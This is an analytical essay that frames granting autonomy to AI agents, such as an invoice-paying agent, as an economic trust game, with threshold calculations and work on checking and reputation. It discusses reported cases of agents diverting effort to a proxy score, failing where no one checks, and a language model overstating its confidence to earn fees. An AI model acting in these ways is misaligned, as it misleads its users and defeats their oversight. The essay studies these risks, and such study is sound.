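# Delegating autonomy to AI agents as a sequential trust problem

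## AI agents, delegation and the trust game

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending payments, rather than only giving answers. Its user has to decide how much it may do before a person checks its work. This decision has the same structure as the trust game, which economists have used in experiments since the 1990s. In the game, one player puts something at risk, and a second player then determines whether the first gains or loses. The experiments show how people behave when they have to move first, and many of the findings are relevant to delegating work to AI agents.

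### Autonomy in steps

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system that includes one or more AI models and acts in an environment. It defines autonomy as the extent to which the developer designs the agent to work without its user's involvement. For the person delegating work, a narrower definition is more useful, in which autonomy is the range of actions an agent may take without a person approving each one. Under both definitions, people choose how much autonomy an agent gets, regardless of its capabilities. Feng and colleagues point out that a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. An agent that can only use a calculator has a great deal of autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised.

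Take the owner of a small firm who spends an evening a week paying suppliers' invoices. The owner now has an AI agent that can read the invoices, match them to orders and send bank transfers. May it pay unasked? The owner can give way by degrees:

1. The agent prepares each payment and the owner approves them one at a time.
2. The agent draws up Friday's list of payments, the owner approves the list, and the agent carries it out.
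3. The owner sets limits in advance (known suppliers only, nothing above $500, no new bank details) and the agent asks only about payments outside them.
4. The agent pays whatever it judges to be due, and the owner reads the bank statement afterwards.

Scales of this kind are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example. Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The owner who sets limits in advance roughly corresponds to their approver. Their observer has even less say than the owner at step four, and can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Most agents operate below the observer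 level, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales.

Programmers already work with all four steps in Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* came out in March 2026, the default was still the first step, which requires the user's approval before every file write and shell command. The current documentation, *Permission modes*, describes the other three: a plan mode that blocks edits until the user approves a plan, rules that allow or forbid particular tools in advance, and a bypass mode that removes nearly all the approval prompts.

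It also describes "auto mode", which has no counterpart in the owner's four steps. A second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place and blocks those that go beyond the request, so the user has to trust the classifier as well as the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on most subscription plans would start in auto mode, and interactive sessions on every plan now do.

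### The trust game

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) gave the trust game its standard form. Two strangers each start with $10. The first mover decides how much of the $10, if any, to send to the second mover. The experimenters triple that amount, so $10 arrives as $30. The second mover then decides how much to send back, and may keep it all. The pair play once and never learn who the other was, which rules out the ordinary reasons for behaving well, such as a reputation to protect, a contract or fear of punishment.

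A purely selfish second mover returns nothing, however much they receive, so a purely selfish first mover who foresees this sends nothing. Both end with $10, for a total of $20, although sending the full amount would have raised the total to $40. Game theorists call this the subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that at every point in the game the player whose turn it is makes the choice that is best for them, given what will follow.

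Hardly anyone played that way. According to EconPort's teaching summary of the experiment, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 first movers sent something and five sent the whole $10. The average amount sent was $5.16. Among the 28 second movers whose partner had sent more than a dollar, 12 gave back a dollar or nothing, and another 12 gave back more than their partner had sent. On average, first movers lost about fifty cents.

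Berg and colleagues then ran the game again with new players, who first read a summary of what the earlier 32 pairs had done. First movers sent about the same as before, $5.36 on average, but second movers returned more, $6.46 on average, so trusting now earned $1.10. The rise in returns is statistically weak, significant only at the 10 percent level. FORRT's *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that the results held up when Ortmann and colleagues repeated the game in 2000 and prompted players to reason strategically, which suggests that the first players' behavior may not have come simply from failing to think the game through.

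These findings have broadly held up since. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, first movers sent 50 percent of their money and second movers returned 37 percent of what they had available, according to *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024). When the experimenter triples the money sent, a first mover breaks even if a third of the tripled amount comes back, so at 37 percent they get back about $1.11 for each dollar sent. The return varies enough between experiments to wipe out that thin margin. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) quotes the economist Colin Camerer's verdict that the return to trust is "around zero".

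Students are not the only people who behave this way. Kovacs and colleagues had 7,236 people play the trust game, in samples representative of six rich countries. First movers sent 60 percent. Second movers returned 34 percent of a larger pot, which included their own starting money.

Some of the money first movers send reflects generosity rather than trust. A first mover who likes the thought of a stranger getting triple the money may send some without expecting any back. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) describes an experiment by James Cox that separated the two motives. First movers sent $5.97 on average in the ordinary game, and $3.63 when the other player could not return any. On those numbers, about 60% of the average transfer did not depend on expecting a return. Kovacs and colleagues likewise found that the best predictor of how much people sent was how much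 they gave away in a separate game of pure giving.

This limits how far the averages apply to AI agents. The firm's owner does not want to make the agent better off, so a large part of what motivates people in the laboratory is missing. Johnson and Mislin also found that the amount sent depends on whether the counterpart is simulated. The structure of the game applies to delegation much better than the 50 percent figure does.

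### The two-choice version and the invoices

Letting players choose an amount from $0 to $10 makes it harder to work out when trust is worthwhile, and much of the later research uses a version with two choices for each player. This version goes back to a game that David Kreps published in 1990. Both players get nothing if the first mover declines to trust. If the first mover trusts, the second can honour the trust, which gives each of them $10, or abuse it, which gives the second mover $15 and costs the first mover $5.

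The payoffs in the table come from *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004), a study of whether people treat trusting a stranger like any other gamble. The first mover can leave each player with $10 or hand over the $10, which becomes $30. The second mover then splits the $30 evenly or keeps $22.

| Outcome | First mover gets | Second mover gets | In the invoice example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
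| Safe (no trust) | $10 | $10 | The owner checks every payment and loses the evening |
| Good (trust honoured) | $15 | $15 | The agent pays the right bills on time and the owner has the evening free |
| Bad (trust abused) | $8 | $22 | The agent pays a forged or duplicate invoice and the money is gone |

The first mover prefers the good outcome, an even split, to the safe outcome of keeping the money, and prefers the safe outcome to the bad one. They would therefore hand over the money if they were certain of an even split and keep it if they were certain of the bad outcome. When they are uncertain, the decision depends on how likely the good outcome is and how far apart the three payoffs are.

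The firm's owner moves first and the agent moves second. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi list four features of a trust situation, taken from the sociologist James Coleman, and delegating the invoices has all four. The owner grants the permission voluntarily. Time passes between the grant and the payment. The agent can misdirect money only if the owner has allowed it to pay. If it does, the owner is worse off than if they had kept the job of paying invoices.

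The second and third features explain where the exposure comes from. At step one, where the owner approves each payment, the order of moves is reversed. The agent proposes a payment before the owner decides, so a bad proposal takes up only a minute of the owner's attention. Once the agent may pay without asking, the owner has committed before seeing what it will do. With each step up, the owner makes more of their decisions before the agent acts. Approving Friday's list falls in between, because the owner has seen what the agent intends to do but not what it then does. This assumes the owner reads what they approve. Feng and colleagues name "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for agents that ask only now and then, and an owner who clicks yes without looking is about as exposed as one who gave permission in advance.

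The owner can also reduce the exposure by limiting what the agent can reach. In Anthropic's documentation, the permission mode determines whether the agent asks before acting, while a separate control, the sandbox (a sealed-off working area), determines what the action can touch once it runs. The owner could similarly give the agent a separate bank account that never holds more than a week's payments. The agent would be just as likely to pay a forged invoice, but the loss could not exceed the account's balance.

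The comparison is weaker on the second mover's side. In the laboratory the second mover gains $22 by abusing trust, which is why selfish reasoning predicts abuse. When the agent pays a forged invoice, the forger gets the money. The backward argument from selfishness, which implied that the first mover should send nothing, therefore does not apply, and the owner has to judge the agent on other grounds. The agent may misread an invoice, fall for a deception, or pursue something other than what the owner wanted, such as clearing the queue regardless of mistakes. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) also casts the human as first mover and the AI as second, and it counts failing, inventing facts and misleading as betrayals of trust. Treating these alike seems right for the owner's bank balance, but the cause still matters for predicting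 what the agent will do next.

The stakes also differ. In the table, the first mover risks losing $2 for a possible gain of $5. When an agent handles someone's money, a single wrong transfer can cost more than a year of free evenings is worth. Kreps's version, in which the first mover can end below zero, is closer to this situation.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Outside economics, most definitions of trust describe a state of mind. Rousseau and colleagues (1998), quoted by Kovacs and colleagues, define trust as "the intention to accept vulnerability" based on positive expectations about another's intentions or behaviour. In an earlier model by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), as Irlenbusch summarises it in *Human Trust in AI* (2026), trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions when one has little means of monitoring or controlling them. By that standard,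 the owner who checks every payment is not trusting the agent, which agrees with the point about the order of moves.

Trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman divide it into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the easiest to apply to an AI agent. For example, an agent that handles invoices needs to read them correctly and notice forgeries. Benevolence and integrity are harder to apply, so here both are treated as a matter of what the agent aims at. Trustworthiness is therefore how likely the second mover is to act as the first mover hoped, given both its ability and its aims. An agent can do well on one of these and poorly on the other.

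Some philosophers hold that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it. According to Duran and Pozzi (2025), as reported by Irlenbusch, reliance can rest on observed regularities, while trust often includes expectations of goodwill, mutual obligations and shared norms. The owner relies on the office boiler to keep working as it has before, and if it fails in January, it has not wronged anyone. A bookkeeper who pays a crony's fake invoice, however, has broken an obligation that they understood. If an AI agent has no goodwill and cannot recognise an obligation, then its failures are not betrayals, and it is a category mistake to speak of trusting it.

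Yan and colleagues think the premise is becoming outdated. They suggest that researchers have mostly not used the trust game to study how people deal with AI, probably because they assumed that AI has no intentions and cannot reciprocate. Yan and colleagues argue that current language models are socially capable enough to make the game worth playing. That is a good reason to run the experiments, but it does not answer the philosophers, because a program can send money back in a game without any goodwill towards the person who gets it.

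The dispute can stay open, because on either view the owner gives permission first, the payment follows, and the firm bears the loss. Whether people feel let down by a machine in the way they feel let down by a person is a separate question that experiments can test. Irlenbusch similarly uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance on AI systems under vulnerability, uncertainty and limited control. From here on, trust likewise refers to behaviour: a person trusts an agent to the extent that they let it act when they stand to lose by what it does.

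Trust in this sense is observable, but it does not reveal the owner's reasons. One owner may let the agent pay because its record is good, and another because they are tired of being asked. Irlenbusch therefore warns that delegation alone does not show whether trust is well placed. Judging that requires knowing how the agent performs.

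## When granting autonomy pays in a single decision

How well the agent has to perform depends on what the owner can gain and lose by letting it act. Let S be the owner's payoff in the safe outcome, G in the good one and L in the bad one, and let p be the probability that the agent produces the good one. An owner who cares only about the average result should delegate when pG + (1 − p)L is at least S, which means p must be at least (S − L)/(G − L). In the payoffs that Bohnet and Zeckhauser used, S is $10, G is $15 and L is $8, so the threshold is 2/7, or about 0.29. The agent could fail seven times in ten and the owner would still average slightly more than $10, because a success gains $5 and a failure loses only $2.

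*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) arrives at the same rule from a different starting point. A user has a task worth r and can either do it themselves, with effort e and certain success, or pay a fee c to an AI agent that may fail. The user should delegate when the agent's chance of success is above 1 − (e − c)/r. If the task is worth $100, the effort is equivalent to $20 and the fee is $5, the threshold is 0.85. This is higher than 0.29 because here the user loses the whole value of the task if the agent fails.

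### Betrayal and control

The owner may lose more than money. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, argue that when a second mover abuses trust, the first mover suffers a psychological loss on top of the material one. Call this loss b. It arises only in the bad outcome, so it lowers L to L − b. People may also value making a decision themselves. Call that value k. The owner gives it up by delegating, whatever the agent then does. Delegation now pays when

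pG + (1 − p)(L − b) − k ≥ S,

and the threshold probability becomes

p ≥ (S − L + b + k) / (G − L + b).

| Case | Calculation | Threshold probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra costs | 2/7 | 0.29 |
| Betrayal cost of $3 | 5/10 | 0.50 |
| Value of control of $1 | 3/7 | 0.43 |
| Both | 6/10 | 0.60 |
| Bad outcome of −$990, no extra costs | 1,000/1,005 | 0.995 |
| Bad outcome of −$90, no extra costs | 100/105 | 0.95 |

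The $3 and the $1 are illustrative, though experimenters have tried to measure both costs. A betrayal cost matters less the more reliable the agent is, and it cannot raise the threshold to 1, however large it gets. But if the value of control, k, exceeds $5, the whole gain from a good outcome, the owner would rather keep the job than give it to even a perfect agent.

Bohnet and colleagues asked each first mover for their threshold, the lowest probability of the good outcome at which they would take the risk, and called it the minimum acceptable probability (MAP). A MAP reflects how much someone likes or dislikes the possible outcomes, and should not depend on how trustworthy they think other people are. Two owners who have watched the same agent do the same work can therefore agree about p and still disagree about whether to delegate.

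The betrayal cost also limits how far insurance can lower the threshold. Suppose an insurer refunds bad payments, so the owner always ends with at least $10. With no betrayal cost, the threshold falls to zero because the owner has nothing to lose, but with a betrayal cost of $3 it is still 0.375. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that if people mind betrayal itself, it is important to make betrayal less likely as well as less expensive. They add that people may enjoy having their trust honored, which would lower the threshold.

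### Rare disasters

The rows with large losses are the most relevant to AI agents. If a bad outcome loses $990, delegating to an agent that gets 99 payments in 100 right leaves the owner with $4.95 on average, less than half of the $10 they would have by doing the work themselves. With an agent that gets 999 in 1,000 right, the average is about $14. A difference of less than one percentage point in accuracy can therefore change which choice is better, and few owners know an agent's accuracy that precisely.

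Raising the value of the good outcome, G, from $15 to $20 would lower the threshold only from 0.995 to 0.990. Limiting the loss helps much more. If the owner gives the agent a separate bank account that limits the worst outcome to −$90, they can tolerate about one bad payment in 20 instead of one in 200.

The threshold therefore depends on the decision. The same agent may be good enough to handle $40 stationery bills but far from good enough to make a first payment to a new supplier. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about agents whose aims differ from the user's. A user who would let an agent take any decision at all must expect to agree with its preferences after learning what it believes and values. That is close to requiring perfect alignment, while delegating one type of decision requires much less.

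In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. On average the box is worth −$12.50, so left to herself she keeps it shut and gets nothing. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before deciding for her, but he judges sums of money by their square roots, so he sometimes opens a box that she would not. His decisions still earn her about $23 on average. With Bob's information and her own aims she would have made $29, so the misalignment costs her $6 and she should delegate anyway. (Herrmann and colleagues also have Alice pay Bob a $50 fee, which on these figures would more than wipe out her gain. The example works for fees up to about $23.)

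They also point out that an agent may face different decisions than its user would have, which they call its reach. An agent that reads the firm's email all night might catch an early-payment discount that the owner would have missed. It might also reply to a fraudster while the owner is asleep. The owner therefore has to compare two different sets of problems, not just ask who would handle a given invoice better.

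### When checking pays

The owner can also delegate and check. Say a check costs m and turns a share q of the bad outcomes into the safe one, because the owner spots the forged invoice and deals with it by hand. Bad outcomes occur with probability 1 − p, and each one that the owner catches saves them S − L. So checking pays when

(1 − p) × q × (S − L) > m.

The check has to come before the agent acts. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a firm whose owner keeps formal authority over an AI agent but cannot reverse what it has already done. Reading the bank statement afterwards has the same weakness, so q is close to zero unless the bank can recall the payment.

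Suppose a check costs the owner 25 cents' worth of time and catches three-quarters of the bad payments. If a bad outcome is worth $8, checking pays only while p, the probability that the agent is right, is below 0.83. If the agent is right 95% of the time, a check saves 7.5 cents on average, which is less than it costs, so the owner should stop checking. If a bad outcome is worth −$990, the same check pays until p reaches 0.9997.

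Checking also makes it reasonable to delegate to a less reliable agent. In the −$990 case, it lowers the threshold from 0.995 to 0.981. A check that caught 99% of bad payments would lower it to 0.68. When the stakes are high, a better check can help the owner more than a somewhat better agent.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who read the agent's step-by-step log missed small errors that had large effects. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) fitted their model to one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases, counting a case as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician got 17 cases right alone and 15 with the AI's help, in about a third less time. The AI alone got 14 right. From these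 results, they estimate that the clinician caught 9% of the AI's errors. The estimate rests on a difference of one case, so it shows how q could be measured but says little about its usual size.

Huang and colleagues' model has the same logic as the condition above, except that the worker also chooses how hard to check, and each further bit of effort catches fewer errors. The worker either does the job by hand, delegates and checks, or delegates without checking. A tiny change in the worker's ability to spot errors can abruptly change which of these they choose. The worker may also be better off skipping checks that their employer would want. In the main numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer, so the worker has less reason to check. A better AI can even make the employer worse off, because a worker who is poor at spotting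 errors may start delegating a job that they would still do more accurately by hand.

People need not be lazy or biased to do this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming a code change as a trade-off, and cites research in which people engaged more when checking took less effort (m) or when the loss from an error (S − L) was more salient. Most of its evidence predates agents that could work alone for long stretches, but there is no obvious reason for the direction of these effects to reverse.

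The high approval rates in usage records are therefore not in themselves proof of carelessness. Someone who reads every line will still approve about 97% of an agent's proposals if the agent is right 97% of the time. Someone who has stopped reading, whether because the stakes are low or because they are bored, will approve all of them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) likewise points out that, in scientific work, a record of only acceptances and rejections does not distinguish a considered approval from a rubber stamp. It would be more informative to see whether people slow down when a mistake would be expensive. An owner who approves a $12,000 transfer as quickly as a $40 one is probably not weighing costs and benefits.

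### The kinds of failure and the developer's interests

An AI agent can let its user down in several ways, and p lumps them all together.

The agent may be incompetent, for example reading $1,500 as $15,000 or accepting a forged letterhead. It may misunderstand its instructions, so that when told to pay everything due this week, it pays a bill that the owner is disputing. Or its aims may conflict with the owner's. If training has rewarded it for clearing queues, it may mark doubtful invoices as matched to finish.

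Pinter models an agent whose aims differ from its owner's. The agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a "proxy score", such as passing a test without solving the problem that the test was meant to measure. It values both the firm's profit and the score, so it diverts capacity until the value it would lose in profit by diverting another unit equals the value it would gain from a higher score. A failed attempt to fix a bug does not count as diversion, because the agent was still doing the work. Pinter lists both misread prompts and proxy-seeking as reasons why an agent's measure of success might differ from its owner's. It is better for the owner to treat the two separately, because clearer instructions help with misreading but may do nothing to stop an agent from pursuing the score.

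The condition for checking is also less reliable for an agent whose aims differ from the owner's than for an incompetent one. An incompetent agent makes mistakes on difficult invoices whether or not anyone checks them. An agent with different aims will fail where those aims conflict with the owner's, which may well be on payments nobody checks. Its record on checked payments would then make it look safer than it is on unchecked ones. Because the condition treats p as fixed, an owner who applied it to such an agent would stop checking too soon.

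The cause may also affect b. Bohnet and colleagues cite a survey by Koehler and Gershoff in which people felt worse about intentional betrayals than about accidental failures with the same consequences, and chose harsher hypothetical punishments for the betrayals.

The developer is a third player with its own interests. It shapes how the agent behaves, may earn more when people delegate more, and usually doesn't bear the loss when an invoice goes astray. If it charges per task, it gains when the agent sounds confident and seldom suggests that the owner do the job by hand.

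Arghal and colleagues study this conflict. In their game, the agent knows its chance of success on a task and tells the user whether that chance is high or low. If the user delegates, the agent collects a fee whether or not it succeeds. Honest reporting cannot last, because if users believed every report, they would blame failures on bad luck, and an agent that falsely reported a high chance would lose nothing. In a single round, the agent has no future business to protect, so if the user delegates only on a high report, a fee-seeking agent will always report high.

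They then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. In a second experiment, the model answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to judge its own chances. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 inside it. Of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, 87% were correct outside the game and 74% inside it.

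For the threshold, this means the agent's own statement is poor evidence about p when someone profits from the delegation. Discounting the statement helps only partly, because bluffing removes the information that would separate hard tasks from easy ones. Arghal and colleagues calculate that the bluffing in the first experiment would make a trusting user lose 68% of the possible gains from delegation, and that a user who understood exactly how the agent bluffs would still suffer 71% of that loss.

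One limitation of the experiment is that the researchers gave the model its fee-earning role in a prompt, whereas a developer's commercial interests would have to reach a deployed agent through its training or instructions. Arghal and colleagues suggest this could happen without bad intent, because developers commonly tune models on human feedback, which earlier research has found can produce flattery and manipulation. That finding does not establish how strongly such tuning affects the agents people now use for payments or programming.

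### How seeing an AI as an agent changes trust

In *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, Bart Vanneste and Phanish Puranam theorize that people's trust in an AI depends on how much agency they see in it, meaning a capacity to think, plan and act. They describe three effects, each corresponding to a part of the threshold calculation.

People who see more agency in an AI will think it more capable, which raises their estimate of p and encourages delegation. They will also expect to feel worse if it lets them down, which raises b and discourages delegation. Finally, they will pay more attention to the trustworthiness of the AI itself, including whether it is benevolent, and less to that of its designer, which can encourage or discourage delegation.

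Giving an agent human traits can make an owner less willing to delegate, even if it also makes the agent seem more capable. Suppose an owner regards the invoice agent as a piece of software, puts p at 0.40 and would feel no betrayal if it failed. The threshold is 0.29, so the owner delegates. The developer then gives the agent a name and a friendly voice, without changing how well it works. The owner now thinks it a little more capable and raises p to 0.45, but would feel a betrayal cost of $3 if it failed. That cost raises the threshold to 0.50, so the owner takes the job back.

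*Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, INSEAD Knowledge's summary of the research for general readers, describes how attention shifts away from the designer: "The more animated the puppet, the less noticeable its strings are." If the theory is right, the more independent an agent seems, the less users will think about the company behind it, even though that company is the player that most clearly has something to gain. In *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping (2024) ran four randomised experiments on the related question of how far people's trust in an AI's creator carries over to the AI, and whether it matters who can steer the system.

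Vanneste and Puranam offer propositions but no measurements of their own. Under their theory, making an AI seem more human can raise or lower trust, so almost any single result would fit. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to measure the effects separately by asking people for both their estimate of p and their threshold.

### The objection that this is a plain gamble

One could reply that an AI agent wants nothing and gains nothing by paying a forged invoice, so delegating to it carries a risk of bad luck but not of betrayal. The owner should then set b to zero, find out the odds and treat the agent like any machine that sometimes breaks. According to an earlier version of *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, technology researchers similarly do not assume that a machine has agency, and speak of "confidence" in it rather than trust.

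The objection may be right about b. *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* found that participants trusted people less than a machine, even after accounting for participants' beliefs about how others would behave. If b is zero for software and $3 for a bookkeeper, an owner should accept an agent at 0.29 but require 0.50 from the bookkeeper.

The gambling analogy is much weaker for p. A wheel's odds don't depend on whether the player is watching, and a wheel doesn't advise the player on whether to bet. A trained system can respond to incentives even if it has no stake in any deeper sense. In Arghal and colleagues' first experiment, the model's reported chances of success changed with what it would earn, although its actual chances stayed the same. The agent's developers do have stakes, and they can change its behaviour with an update.

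A decision can be a plain gamble even when another party has a stake in the outcome, as when someone plays a casino's slot machine. The machine's odds are fixed and a regulator can inspect them, so the player does not have to wonder what it is aiming at. Delegating to an AI agent would be close to a plain gamble if its owner knew its odds for each type of task and could be sure that they stayed the same when nobody was checking. That may be nearly true for a narrow job with a long record, such as matching invoices to orders, but it is not for an agent with access to the firm's email and bank account.

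### Comparison with delegating to people

Economists have long studied how a boss should delegate to a subordinate who knows more and wants something slightly different. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) lists Holmström (1984), Aghion and Tirole (1997) and Dessein (2002) among the main works. Holmström considered a boss who cannot reward good decisions by contract but can limit which decisions the subordinate may make. The closer their interests, the wider the limits should generally be. The owner who allows payments only to known suppliers and only up to $500 is applying this idea.

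Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over what happens, which tends to go to whoever has the information. An owner who approves payments they cannot judge keeps only formal authority. In their theory, subordinates who are given formal authority put more effort into finding good projects because they know the boss will not overrule them. This benefit has no clear counterpart for an AI agent, which will not work harder on the invoices if the owner stops supervising it.

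The risk of dismissal and prosecution also makes employees less likely to commit fraud, such as a bookkeeper paying a friend's fake invoice. An AI agent has no salary to lose, so the owner has to rely on limits, checks, and the developer's own risk of being sued or damaging its reputation.

Herrmann and colleagues also point out that the owner of an AI agent has to estimate its aims as well as its ability, often from little more than the payments it has made so far. The classic models assume that the boss already knows how far the subordinate's interests differ from their own and can set the limits accordingly.

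## How trust builds or fails over repeated delegation

The payments an agent has already made are evidence about the next one. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the agent gets 95% of payments right and a 0.4 chance that it gets only 70% right, which makes the chance of a correct payment 0.85. The agent then proposes ten payments, the owner checks them all, and all ten are correct. A 95% agent would manage such a run about 60% of the time and a 70% agent about 3% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the owner's belief that this is the better agent becomes

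(0.6 × 0.599) / (0.6 × 0.599 + 0.4 × 0.028) ≈ 0.97,

and the chance that the next payment is right rises to 0.94. If a bad payment would leave the owner with −$35, the threshold probability is 0.90. The owner should therefore keep approving payments at first, and could stop after four correct ones.

A failure moves the belief much further than a success. The weaker agent is six times as likely as the stronger one to get a payment wrong, so it takes about six successes to offset one failure. A failure after the ten successes would lower the belief to 0.84 and the chance of a correct payment to 0.91, which is just enough to keep delegating. A second failure would lower that chance to 0.82, and the owner should take the job back. Later sections cover experiments on how closely real users follow this arithmetic.

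When a bad payment gives the owner a payoff of −$990, an agent must get at least 99.5% of payments right to justify delegation, and a short record is nearly useless for judging whether it does. An agent that gets 99% right falls below this threshold, but it still has a 37% chance of making 100 payments without a mistake and about a 5% chance of making 300.

### When good and bad agents look the same

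The owner learned something from the ten payments because the two possible agents differ in how often they get such payments right. Suppose instead that both get 95% of small payments right and differ only on large ones, which one gets right 95% of the time and the other 70%. A correct small payment is then equally likely from either agent, so the owner's belief that the agent is the better one stays at 0.6 however many small payments it makes. The chance that it will get a large payment right is still 0.85. An owner who treated ten correct small payments as evidence about large ones would put that chance at 0.94 and delegate when they should not.

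This could easily happen with invoices. Few forgers would bother to forge a $40 stationery bill, so an agent that cannot recognise a forgery may still have a perfect record on those bills.

An untrustworthy second mover may also behave well on purpose. In the two-choice trust game, the second mover gets $10 if not trusted, $15 for honouring trust and $22 for abusing it. Suppose the same pair plays ten rounds and the first mover never trusts again after an abuse. The first mover thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the second mover always honours trust and a 0.4 chance that they are purely selfish. A selfish second mover who abuses trust in round nine gets $22 and then $10, or $32 in total. Waiting until round ten brings $15 and then $22, or $37 in total. The selfish player therefore honours trust for nine rounds, as a trustworthy one would, and abuses it in the tenth.

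At the start of round ten, the first mover's belief is still 0.6, well above the threshold of 0.29, so trusting once more is reasonable. But if the last round could leave the first mover with −$90, the threshold would be 0.95, and trusting would not be reasonable even after nine honoured rounds.

A much smaller doubt can produce the same good behaviour. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, took up a puzzle posed by Reinhard Selten. A chain store faces 100 potential rivals in turn. A price war costs it more than sharing the market, so it will not fight the last rival, when there is nobody left to deter. Rivals can work this out, so fighting the second-last would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier rival. Yet most people would expect the store to fight early on.

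Kreps and Wilson let the rivals suspect that the store might enjoy fighting. Suppose the rivals put the chance of this at one in ten, and each would gain as much from entering peacefully as it would lose in a fight. Even a store that dislikes fighting would fight any of the first 96 rivals that entered, because giving in once would reveal that dislike. The rivals expect this, so the first 97 stay out.

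The rivals learn nothing about the store during that time, because none of them enters and the store never has to choose whether to fight. Even if an early rival did enter, both kinds of store would fight, so the fight would not tell them apart. Likewise, an owner who gives the agent nothing to do gets no evidence about it, however long they wait.

*The Trust-Building Game* (Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman, 2025) cites a laboratory experiment by Cochard and colleagues (2004) in which people played a repeated trust game. The amounts sent and returned rose over time, but trust often fell suddenly near the end.

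A companion paper, *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), defines a player's reputation as others' beliefs about the player's unknown characteristics, which they use to predict what the player will do. A reputation is worth more, and a player will give up more to build it, when the game lasts longer and the player values later rounds more. A player can have a reputation only if others are unsure of the player's characteristics. For example, rivals who were certain that the store preferred to share the market would ignore even a long record of price wars.

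How well this theory applies to an AI agent depends on what is wrong with the agent. An incompetent agent does not save its mistakes for large payments, although large payments may expose its weaknesses. An agent with its own aims has a reason to wait for a large payment only if it foresees later rounds and cares about them. The developer has future business to protect, so the theory fits the developer's choices better than those of most agents.

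### Starting small

Partners who are unsure of each other often begin with low stakes. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, models a long partnership in which the two sides jointly set the stakes and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. Starting small is the only plan that satisfies a strong condition on renegotiation, which roughly requires that the partners would not want to switch to another plan midway. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) studies the equilibria that are best for the partners. In these equilibria too, the stakes generally start low and grow, and untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly. Two trustworthy partners can eventually cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at the start.

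Both sides are uncertain in these models. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) studies a version closer to the owner's situation, in which one player picks the size of a project each period and the other then cooperates or betrays.

How fast the stakes grow matters as much as where they start. In the two-choice trust game, a selfish second mover might value a dollar in the next round at only 40 cents today, perhaps because they may be replaced before then. Abusing trust now gains them $12 over the safe outcome. Honouring it now and abusing it next round gains them $5 plus $4.80 (40% of $12) times the stakes' growth factor. If the stakes grow by less than about 46% per round, the selfish player abuses trust immediately, and the first mover learns that they are selfish while the stakes are still small. If the stakes triple, the selfish player waits, and the first mover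 learns nothing from the first round.

The 46% depends on the invented figure of 40 cents, but increases should always be slower when the opponent is patient. An owner worried about an agent's aims would therefore do better to raise its payment limit from $500 to $700 than to $5,000. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, in *Starting Small*, reach a similar conclusion for a prisoner's dilemma played twice, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They assume that some people will cooperate if the other person is likely enough to do the same. Putting more of the stakes into the second round can then increase cooperation, provided the second-round stakes are larger "but not too much larger" than those in the first.

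Starting small can also test ability. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, describe buyers who place a trial order with a supplier in a developing country to find out whether it can handle a large project. The trial order is informative only to the extent that it needs the same skills as the project. The firm's owner would learn more by letting the agent propose large payments for approval, or by slipping in a few forged invoices for large sums, than by having it pay stationery bills. These tests give relevant evidence without risking the money, provided that the agent behaves the same way when it is free to pay.

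### Checking less as trust grows

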